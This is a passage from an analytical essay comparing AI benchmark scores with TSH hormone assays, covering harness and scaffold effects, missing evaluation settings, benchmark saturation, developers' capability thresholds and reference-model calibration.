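| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, where low effort did worse than none, but hardly mattered with the adapted harness. One possible reason is that the adapted harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning, while the Standard harness makes the model rely on the notes it chooses to keep. A model that thinks briefly and writes poor notes then has to work out the game again. In HAL, more effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so it does not reliably raise scores in general.

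The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it similar memory features. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran that test itself and used the public games. But the adapted harness alone could not have produced the newer model's 99.9%; the newer model must have been much better at using it.

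### Percentage points and percent

These gaps are in percentage points, whereas the TSH differences in earlier sections were percentages of a concentration. A rise in score from 50% to 60% is 10 points, but 20% of the original score. The table converts some of the AI gaps into relative differences, and its last column gives the relative difference in failed tasks or wrong answers.

| Model and benchmark | What changed | Lower and higher score | Gap in points | Extra successes at the higher score | Extra failures at the lower score |
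|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, GPQA-Diamond | Prompt and temperature | 74%, 80% | 6 | 8% | 30% |
| LLaMA 65B, MMLU | Method of reading answers | 48.8%, 63.7% | 14.9 | 31% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench | Scaffold | 58.0%, 79.8% | 21.8 | 38% | 108% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Tau2-Bench retail | Simulated customer | 57.0%, 80.7% | 23.7 | 42% | 123% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Memory | 70.3%, 100% | 29.7 | 42% (efficiency score) | Not applicable |

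Several of the relative gaps are close to the 40% by which Roche's TSH results exceeded Abbott's in the British patients Kalaria and colleagues studied. The overall spread can look similar too. The nine Terminal-Bench scores for Claude Opus 4.6 have a standard deviation of 9.7% of their average (6.7 points), while the averages of the 14 TSH assays in the 2017 trial had a spread of 9.5% before recalibration.

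The resemblance depends on counting successes. Counting failures instead gives the same nine entries a spread of 22%, and nothing about the benchmark makes either count more correct. TSH doesn't have this problem, because a concentration has a natural zero and no fixed maximum. A score can't go above 100%, so a good model can gain few points even if a better scaffold removes most of its remaining failures.

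It is fairer to compare the difference between methods with the differences people want to detect. In the Polish study, healthy adults under 40 had TSH values from 0.63 to 4.51 mIU/L, a sevenfold range. On the logarithmic scale that suits TSH, a 40% difference between assays covers about a sixth of that range. On SWE-bench Pro, changing the scaffold changed the score by about twice the range of scores across the six leading models.

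The AI problem looks much worse by that measure, but the six models were all near the top of the field, while the Polish range covered nearly all healthy adults of that age. Adding weaker models would widen the range of scores on SWE-bench Pro, and a change of scaffold would be less likely to reverse the order of models that were further apart.

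## What stands in for a reference range when an AI score is published?

A laboratory that reports a TSH of 4.5 mIU/L gives the doctor a unit, a reference interval and, if it follows good practice, the name of the assay. An AI score often comes with only the names of the model and the benchmark. A reader can't tell from these how the evaluator ran the test or whether the score is high.

### Settings that don't reach the reader

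In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information the public record contains. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, harness logs and community contributions. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric (the scoring rule) into 50,461 entries, then checked each entry for the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, these are only the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

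Of the 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent entry lacked both the plan and the limits. The check was also lenient, since it didn't require the hardware or the random seed, a number that lets someone repeat the same random choices.

Developers gave less information than outside evaluators. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both had reported results, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average. Developers may disclose more than this suggests, because a temperature mentioned only in an appendix might be missing from the database. But people who look up scores on a leaderboard won't see that appendix.

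Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart, and after an afternoon of reading they still didn't know which to cite. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they examined 12 papers that introduced benchmarks, along with the papers' code, and scored each from 0 to 1 on how fully it described the benchmark version, harness, model settings, costs and types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question sets averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models.

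One auditor did all the scoring, and some decisions were debatable. The original SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness because it tested models without an agent scaffold, although the auditor could have marked that item "not applicable". With so few papers, the averages are only a rough guide.

Missing settings would matter less if several evaluators had tested each model and got similar scores. But in the *Evaluation Cards* data, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Results reported only by the developer were more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%), which is a concern because the choice of scaffold can change an agent's score a lot.

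Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the about 900 pairs with more than one reporting party. Among the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 (51.9%). The first figure is probably lower because it includes pairs whose parties used different metrics on the same benchmark, so their scores can't be compared. The 51.9% is therefore a better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, though evaluators may have concentrated on popular models and benchmarks.

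The 5% limit is the same whatever the size of the benchmark. On 30 mathematics problems, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which could easily be luck. On the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a three-point gap would be almost impossible to explain by chance, but it could still fall within the limit. So the 51.9% includes some differences due to chance and leaves out some real ones.

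### A common record for scores

Reuel and colleagues took their data on evaluation runs from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that Batzner and colleagues built. Each record is a structured text file that software can read. Four blocks cover who ran and reported the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the results. An optional fifth block holds the model's answer to each question.

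The record also indicates whether a higher or lower score is better, since 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a coding test. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know, and the record shows it as missing, so nobody mistakes a program's default for the setting the evaluator used.

Such a record can clear up confusion about units. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The formula is

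perplexity = exp(total prediction error / number of units of text).

Perplexity can be calculated per word or per token. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues give a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, with the same total error. The logarithms of the two figures differ by a factor of 1.28, so this text has about 1.28 tokens per word. Anyone who knows this ratio and the unit used can convert one figure exactly into the other. TSH has no such fixed factor for converting between international units and micrograms.

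The format can't recover settings that nobody reported. Batzner and colleagues gave equal weight to each of the database's 31 source formats and found the model's name in 100% of records, the metric in 77% and the temperature in 23%. The service or platform that ran the model was unknown for 98% of all results.

Even a complete record does not make scores from different harnesses agree. It can show that two evaluators used different settings, but measuring the effect of the difference may require another test. The format works best for text-based tests of single models and only partly covers groups of agents and ratings based on people's preferences.

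### No healthy population of models

A reader who knows every setting used in an AI evaluation may still not know whether a score of 62% is high. Clinicians can use a reference interval to judge whether a TSH result is high because laboratories can identify the healthy people needed to set the interval without relying on their TSH.

AI models have no equivalent of health, so evaluators would have to decide what a model ought to be able to do before they could choose a group of "healthy" models. They could instead calculate an interval from all tested models, but that would reflect which models people choose to test. In the database of Batzner and colleagues, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. Including thousands of old or small models would widen the range without making it more meaningful.

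The range would also go out of date quickly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) surveyed published scores in August 2026, and the highest it listed for ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2%, from Claude Opus 5. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, so an upper limit based on August's models would have been far too low.

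A more basic problem is that a typical score may not be acceptable. If most new models could break into company networks, a model with that ability would fall within the central 95% and still be dangerous. A TSH interval would have the same fault if the laboratory based it on people with undetected thyroid disease. Ranking current models can help a customer choose between them, but it doesn't show that the best one is good enough or that the typical one is safe.

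### Humans, rivals and error bars

Human performance is a steadier comparison, because people's abilities change much more slowly than models'. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, uses human experts in its tests of cyber skills. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the longest task the model can complete reliably, measured by the time an expert would need.

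In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer estimate implies that the time horizon grows about 5.9-fold a year, and the older one about 2.8-fold.

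Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep rising as models improve. But the result depends on which experts set the times, how familiar they were with the tasks, and how much text the model may process, which the AI Security Institute capped at 2.5 million tokens for this estimate. In a separate set of hacking exercises, the institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens on easier tasks and 50 million on harder ones, and it published both limits and the number of runs with the results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, but it might have scored lower with a smaller token limit.

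A human average also lacks the spread that makes a reference interval useful. OpenAI's estimate that human testers averaged 48% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how many of them a model scoring 60% would beat. The average is closer to a decision limit, except that there is no guideline for what to do when a model passes it.

Developers can also compare a model with its rivals, but the rivals' scores may not exist. Agarwal and Jain looked for the best published scores for leading, mid-sized and Indian models on seven general benchmarks. Nine of the 21 cells in their table were empty, and only two benchmarks had scores for all three groups.

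Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 98.6% on the mathematics test MATH-500. None of the leading or mid-sized models in the survey had a published score on it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Sarvam-105B scored 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. If a developer reported only the mathematics score, its model could look much closer to the leaders than it is. A missing score could mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran it and didn't publish the result.

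Error bars show how much a score might change by chance. The record format of Batzner and colleagues can include them, but averaged across sources, only 30% of records give the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate. Even a correct error bar usually covers only random error. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores were 15 points apart, but their error bars would have been narrow and could have made readers more confident in a misleading comparison.

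### A score published with its conditions

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test result along with many of the conditions behind it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes how OpenAI's models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and its builders hadn't deliberately left a way in. The table sets the result for GPT-6.2 Astra beside the parts of a TSH report.

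| TSH report | Zero Energy report |
|---|---|
| Patient's serum | GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off |
| Assay | A simulated company network with no planted way in |
| Result in mIU/L | Success in 12 out of 12 runs |
| Note about a problem with the sample | A set-up error gave the model a head start |
| Reference interval | None, but an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt |

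Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a total of 12 runs. The institute's summary refers to "every completed run", which leaves open whether any runs ended early. If the 12 runs were independent and the model's true success rate were p, the chance of 12 successes would be p¹². That chance falls below 5% when p is less than about 0.78, so the result is good evidence of a success rate above 78% under these conditions.

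Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, which limits what the result shows, and that the set-up error makes the result harder to interpret. We can't tell from the number of successes whether the model would have got in without the head start.

Switching off the safeguards makes sense when measuring what a model can do, because a refusal would hide its skill. The public version has safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that its Astra model declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who knows that the institute tested the models without safeguards won't mistake 12 successes out of 12 for an ordinary user's success rate.

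### Developers' thresholds as decision limits

Some AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if a model reaches them. These thresholds work like decision limits, because the developer has said it will act however common the capability is among other models. But they have no set score equivalent to the 10 mIU/L at which a raised TSH is treated.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capabilities if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how often an attack must succeed.

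Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided it could not rule out the Critical level. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI based the decision on expert assessments as well as test results. OpenAI said the classification required extra safeguards before release. Adding safeguards when a model might have reached that level is cautious, like treating a patient whose TSH could be above 10 given measurement error.

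Success on Zero Energy fits the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well, and the institute said its result supported the Critical rating. But the test covered one simulated network, so it can't show that a model could attack many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any Elite challenges. Someone who saw only the Elite results might have thought the Critical rating was premature.

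Irregular's difficulty levels may not be a reliable scale for models, either. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Using the Elite category as a cut-off would assume that the categories rank difficulty for models as they do for people.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold that success on Zero Energy could cross. Its table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking skill might help a misaligned model carry out sabotage, but the misalignment threshold also depends on how much people rely on the model and what it can access, and a test on a simulated network doesn't measure either.

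The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set the cyber threshold by whether a model's help with high-impact attacks would add severe expected harm. To apply it, an evaluator would need to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they could already do without it. Success on Zero Energy would be relevant evidence, but it couldn't show on its own whether a model crosses this threshold. The same result supports a Critical rating at OpenAI and crosses no cyber threshold at Anthropic.

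Even a threshold that includes numbers can be hard to apply. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the automated research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Evidence that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress could also meet the threshold. But Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

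The consequences of crossing a threshold can change too. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and one of them changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model could therefore move above or below a threshold without any change in its test results.

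## Do new benchmarks replace old ones as new generations of TSH assay did?

The first TSH assays could not distinguish a low TSH from a normal one, and many AI benchmarks can no longer distinguish between the best models. AI researchers respond by making harder benchmarks, much as manufacturers made more sensitive assays. But doctors kept the same unit when the assays improved, whereas each new benchmark has its own scale.

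### Three generations of assay

An overactive thyroid suppresses TSH, so doctors need to measure very low TSH concentrations to detect the condition. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues date the first generation of assays to 1965, with a sensitivity of about 1.0 mIU/L. The second generation reached 0.1 in 1986 and the third 0.01 in 1990. A first-generation assay could detect the high TSH of an underactive thyroid, but it could not distinguish a suppressed TSH from a normal one, because healthy people can have a TSH of 0.4.

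Doctors worked around this by injecting thyrotropin-releasing hormone, which prompts the pituitary to release TSH. If TSH did not rise, the thyroid was probably overactive. Second-generation assays made the injection unnecessary. According to Endotext, they also let researchers find the lower limit of the reference interval, about 0.3 to 0.4 mIU/L, but could not distinguish mild overactivity from severe. Mild cases typically have a TSH between 0.05 and 0.3 mIU/L, and much of that range was too low for these assays to measure well.

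Third-generation assays are also more precise at 0.1 mIU/L, the level at which most guidelines recommend considering an overactive thyroid. Faix and Thienpont, in *Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone*, call this their major advantage. If an assay has a coefficient of variation of 20% at 0.1 mIU/L, about 95% of repeated results for a serum at that level will fall between 0.06 and 0.14. Two single results would have to differ by about 55% before a doctor could be confident that the patient's TSH had changed.

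### Finding an assay's lower limit

Functional sensitivity is the lowest concentration an assay measures with acceptable repeatability, conventionally a coefficient of variation of 20% or less. *Current status and performance goals for serum thyrotropin (TSH) assays* (1996) sets out a standard way to find it. The laboratory prepares several pools of human serum with low TSH and measures each at least ten times, in random order, over six to eight weeks. It then calculates the coefficient of variation for each pool. If this is 25% at 0.01 mIU/L and 15% at 0.02 mIU/L, the functional sensitivity is about 0.015 mIU/L.

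Testing over weeks matters because results drift when laboratories start new batches of reagents. A quicker method is to measure a sample without TSH many times and find the smallest result distinguishable from zero, but this makes the assay seem more sensitive. *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone Measurement Using a Third Generation Immunometric Assay* reports both figures for one product. Its sensitivity was 0.003 mIU/L based on 20 measurements of a sample without TSH, but its coefficient of variation had already reached 22% at the higher concentration of 0.009 mIU/L.

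Manufacturers once advertised assays as "ultrasensitive" or "supersensitive", terms with no scientific definition. In its methods for a 2001–2002 national health survey, the CDC described a product called IMx Ultrasensitive hTSH II as meeting the criteria for a second-generation assay.

Even the generation number can mislead, because "third generation" is a rounded label. In the 2017 harmonisation trial, Thienpont and colleagues left bioMérieux's assay, whose leaflet gave a lower limit of 0.05 mIU/L, out of the 11-assay consensus because it was "not real 3rd generation". Eleven of the other leaflets stated a functional sensitivity. Only four were at or below 0.01 mIU/L, and the other seven ranged from 0.014 to 0.020.

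Laboratories may not achieve the sensitivity stated in the assay's leaflet. Faix and Thienpont suspect that most don't regularly check their precision at low TSH concentrations, because they would have to make their own serum pools to do so.

TSH assays still disagreed after they became more sensitive. In the 2017 trial, before recalibration, the assays' typical deviations from the consensus for TSH below 0.5 mIU/L ranged from 41% below it (Ortho) to 23% above it (Mindray).

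### Scores that bunch together

A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. If the questions are too hard, every model scores near zero or near the score expected from guessing. If they are too easy, the best models all score near the maximum, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness.

The 20% rule for TSH can be adapted to show roughly where the upper limit lies. Near the maximum, models differ mainly in how many questions they get wrong. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the coefficient of variation of its number of wrong answers is

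√(s / (n(1 − s))).

On a 500-question benchmark, the standard error of the number of wrong answers reaches 20% of that number at a score of about 95%, or 24 wrong answers. This 20% limit falls at a score of about 89% for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and 99% for a benchmark of 2,500. A larger benchmark can therefore distinguish between stronger models, provided its answer key is correct.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, or four to nine wrong answers each. Sarvam-105B's 98.6% falls inside that range.

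To measure how tightly the scores bunch, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error. They call the result R and calculate

saturation index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. For MATH-500, the gap is 1 point and the standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

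The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers measured benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14, which they would class as low, even though the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, too small to be significant at the usual 5% level. When they checked the effect of using the full number of questions, about four-fifths of the benchmarks changed category but the ranking changed little, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

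Some of their other findings are weaker than they sound. They found no advantage in keeping the questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors. Saturation rose with age, from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but the researchers say this trend was not statistically significant.

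Scores can also bunch well below 100%. On LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, the five best models scored around 79%, within 1.1 points of one another. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a new kind of model might still do much better. Faulty marking can produce the same pattern. They cite OpenAI's finding that, in SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct programs. The index can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only how close the scores are.

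### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the final set has 2,500 across more than 100 subjects.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on the benchmark, reported a top score of 8%, or about 200 correct answers out of 2,500. That is enough to measure the score fairly precisely, though some of the answers could be lucky guesses. Scores then spread out, and in the data Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five models spanned 11.4 points and the saturation index was 0.22. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools, and this may explain part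 of the rise.

The true maximum score may be below 100%, so a score of 74.2% may leave less room for improvement than it seems to. If one in ten answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 90%. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* calls this limit the noise ceiling and describes a revised version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to when models reach it. Its maintainers have corrected questions over the past year with help from outside experts, and in September 2026 they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones.

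Replacing easy questions with harder ones lowers scores even if the models stay the same. Suppose a model answers 740 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. The maintainers remove 200 that it got right and add 200 harder ones, and it answers 40 of the new ones correctly. Its score falls from 74% to 58%.

A refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, has also appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in the company's index of overall model ability, and the company measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on it in October 2026. The six-point gap between that score and Anthropic's 74.2% from the following month can't show how much AI improved, because the two figures come from different models on different question sets.

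### The same hormone but different tasks

A TSH of 2.0 mIU/L on a third-generation assay should mean the same as 2.0 on a second-generation one, because both measure the same hormone in the same unit. A laboratory can check this by running both assays on the same sera. Below 0.1 mIU/L the older assay can't serve as a comparison, but the laboratory can dilute a serum by half and see whether the new assay's result halves. The evaluation of the third-generation product reported good results on this kind of check, called parallelism, and on another in which researchers added known amounts of TSH.

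Benchmarks have no equivalent of dilution. Nobody can halve a model's ability and check that its score on the new benchmark halves too.

However, results from older and newer assays were not fully comparable. Faix and Thienpont report that the upper limit of normal TSH was about 10 mIU/L with first-generation assays and fell to about 5 with later ones. TSH shares one of its two protein chains with other pituitary hormones, and they say the most likely explanation is that the newer antibodies bound fewer molecules other than TSH. If so, the older assays were partly measuring other molecules, and a patient's result could have fallen when the laboratory changed assays even though the thyroid was no better. Both old and new assays were at least meant to measure TSH, so laboratories could treat the difference as an error.

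A new benchmark often changes what evaluators are trying to measure. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a test of customer service in telecoms with one in banking, partly because the new tasks better separated the leading models. In September, it dropped GPQA-Diamond as saturated and added a test of reasoning over long documents. A model could gain on the revised index because it reads long documents well, without knowing any more science, and that gain would not be an error in either version.

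### Running both versions on the same models

The simplest way to link two versions of a benchmark is to test the same models on both, with the same harness and settings. Artificial Analysis in effect did this when it replaced version 3.0 of its index with version 4.0, which VentureBeat describes as deliberately harder. The table combines the older scores reported by Aigazine, a news site, with the newer ones from The Decoder.

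| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |

We can estimate a conversion from the three models scored on both scales. Without them, a reader might think that AI had become much worse. Multiplying their old scores by 0.68 gives 50, 50 and 48, all within two points of the new scores. This is accurate enough to place an older model roughly on the new scale, but not to rank the leaders, because Claude Opus 4.5 moved ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the new scale. The three models' scores are also too similar to tell us much about how to convert a score of 30.

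Humanity's Last Exam changed less. In April 2025 its makers cut the set to 2,500 questions, removing questions with errors that the public had reported and questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. They identified the easily searched questions by looking for ones that a model answered correctly only when it could search, then checking each by hand. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that models scored similarly on the old and new versions, and Scale AI kept the old leaderboard under a separate name. The result is reassuring for models without search, but a model with search could have lost more points because the makers had removed questions on which search helped.

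Artificial Analysis rescored models again in August 2026 after improving how it marked several tests. The new scores were slightly higher, and the ranking was largely the same. When a revision only fixes the marking, a small correction may be enough to keep old scores usable.

Converting scores after a larger revision requires testing models across a wide range of ability on both versions. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on an old benchmark and 15%, 30% and 55% on its replacement. A score of 40% on the new benchmark then corresponds to 68% on the old one, by linear interpolation. The 20-point steps on the old benchmark match steps of 15 and 25 points on the new one, so no single factor would convert every score.

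The link between old and new scores fails where models score near the top or bottom of either benchmark. Five models that all score 99% on the old benchmark might score from 40% to 70% on the new one, and their old scores can't predict which will do best. Evaluators therefore need to run both versions before the old one saturates, much as the thyroid committee measures each new panel of sera before the previous one runs out.

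Keeping some of the old questions in the new version would also help. HLE-Rolling began as a copy of Humanity's Last Exam, so evaluators could report a separate score on the questions both versions share. If a model scored higher on those questions than an earlier model had under the same conditions, changes to the rest of the test could not explain the gain.

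## Could a reference model or a consensus scale do the work of a calibrator?

Laboratories use calibrators to put their results on a shared scale. AI evaluators could try to do the same by all using one harness, or by keeping their own harnesses and correcting the scores with a model that everyone tests. They could also estimate a common scale from published scores, or give one model to several evaluators and see how far their results differ.

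### One harness for everyone

If every evaluator used the same harness, differences between harnesses couldn't distort comparisons between models. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, a small program for software-repair tasks, usually good enough for comparing models. It recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. It warns against customising the scaffold for each model, because evaluators may keep adjusting it until the benchmark score goes up.

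HAL, the project that tested nine models on nine benchmarks, used standard scaffolds. Its researchers assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely linked, so that one scaffold would suit every model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) explains why they began to doubt this. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with HAL's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model with Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The HAL team confirmed the result. The Claude Code run also cost less, at $87 compared with $169.

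The HAL team suggested two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the first is right, a neutral scaffold will understate the abilities of models trained to work with their developers' own tools. If the second is right, any standard scaffold will go out of date, and evaluators will have to rerun old models each time they replace it.

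A standard scaffold doesn't always hold a model back, though. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with their developers' own scaffolds and with METR's defaults. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither developer's scaffold gave a longer time horizon than the defaults. One of the scaffolds in the comparison, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. So Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on one set of tasks but gave no advantage on another. Evaluators would need to check each benchmark for such an advantage before assuming that a standard scaffold is fair.

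A ranking from a common harness may also hold only for that harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a controlled experiment with three models that had similar scores on a public coding leaderboard. The researchers ran each model twice with each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one retried them and shortened the record the model had to read. The full one added checks on the model's work and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

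| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

Each model came first with one of the harnesses. The winning margins were only 2.5, 0.5 and 2 points, which could easily be chance on 100 tasks. But an evaluator who used only one harness would have published its ranking with no sign that another harness might reverse it.

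Using a standard harness would be like every hospital buying the same TSH assay. Results would agree much better, but nobody would learn whether the assay reads too high or too low, and older results from other assays would remain hard to compare. *Stop Comparing* accepts a fixed harness as one valid approach but notes that it would also hide progress in harnesses. As an alternative, it proposes testing every model with several harnesses and reporting how much the scores change, which multiplies the cost.

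### Correcting scores with a reference model

Evaluators who want to keep their own harnesses could all test the same extra model as a reference. Suppose this reference model scores 50% with harness A and 60% with harness B. An evaluator who uses B could subtract 10 points from the scores of the other models it tests to compare them with scores from A.

A simple model shows when this works:

score = M + H + I + e

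M is what the model contributes, H is the harness's effect on every model, I is any extra effect of that harness on that particular model, and e is chance. Subtracting the reference model's shift removes the change in H, because every model shares it, but not differences in I. It also adds the reference model's chance error to every corrected score.

To work as a calibrator, a reference model must be commutable, just as reference materials for TSH must be. A reference model is commutable between two harnesses if switching from one to the other shifts its score in the same way as it shifts the scores of the models that evaluators want to correct.

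Subtracting one number from every score also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so if two harnesses really rank a pair of models differently, no such correction can make their scores agree.

### A trial on 15 tasks

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* contains enough data to try the correction. The researchers ran three models on the same 15 customer-service tasks from tau-bench, using each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. The table converts the published scores into tasks solved, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference model and the tool-calling scaffold as the standard. Sonnet solved three fewer tasks with the react scaffold than with tool-calling, so the correction adds three to the other models' react results.

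| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 (reference) | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, corrected | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

A perfect correction would turn every result for Haiku and GPT-4o into 10. With the other three scaffolds, correction reduced their results' average distance from 10 from 1.8 tasks to 0.8. Haiku and GPT-4o also seem to work as references. The average error falls from 1.5 tasks to 0.8 with Haiku as the reference, and from 1.7 to 1.0 with GPT-4o.

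Almost all of this improvement comes from the react scaffold, which was the worst for all three models. When react is excluded, correcting with Sonnet or GPT-4o leaves the average error unchanged at one task, and correcting with Haiku doubles it from half a task to one. A reference model can therefore help when a scaffold is bad for every model, but these data provide no evidence that it helps with smaller differences.

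Even the improvement with react could be luck. In the identical rerun with the tool-calling scaffold, Sonnet scored 0.867 instead of 0.733. If we use the rerun as Sonnet's baseline, the corrected results miss by an average of 1.5 tasks, barely better than the 1.8 without correction.

Two of the 15 tasks had a different outcome in the rerun. If that rate is typical, the difference between two runs on 15 tasks has a standard error of √((2/15)/15), or about 9 points. The correction depends on two such differences, one for the reference model and one for the model under test, so its standard error would be about 13 points even if the reference model were perfectly commutable. Reducing that to 3 points would take a benchmark of about 300 tasks, or 20 runs of these 15. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two changed outcomes.

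The researchers drew no firm conclusions from this table either. They also say that Haiku 4.5 played the customer in every run, including those that tested Haiku 4.5 itself.

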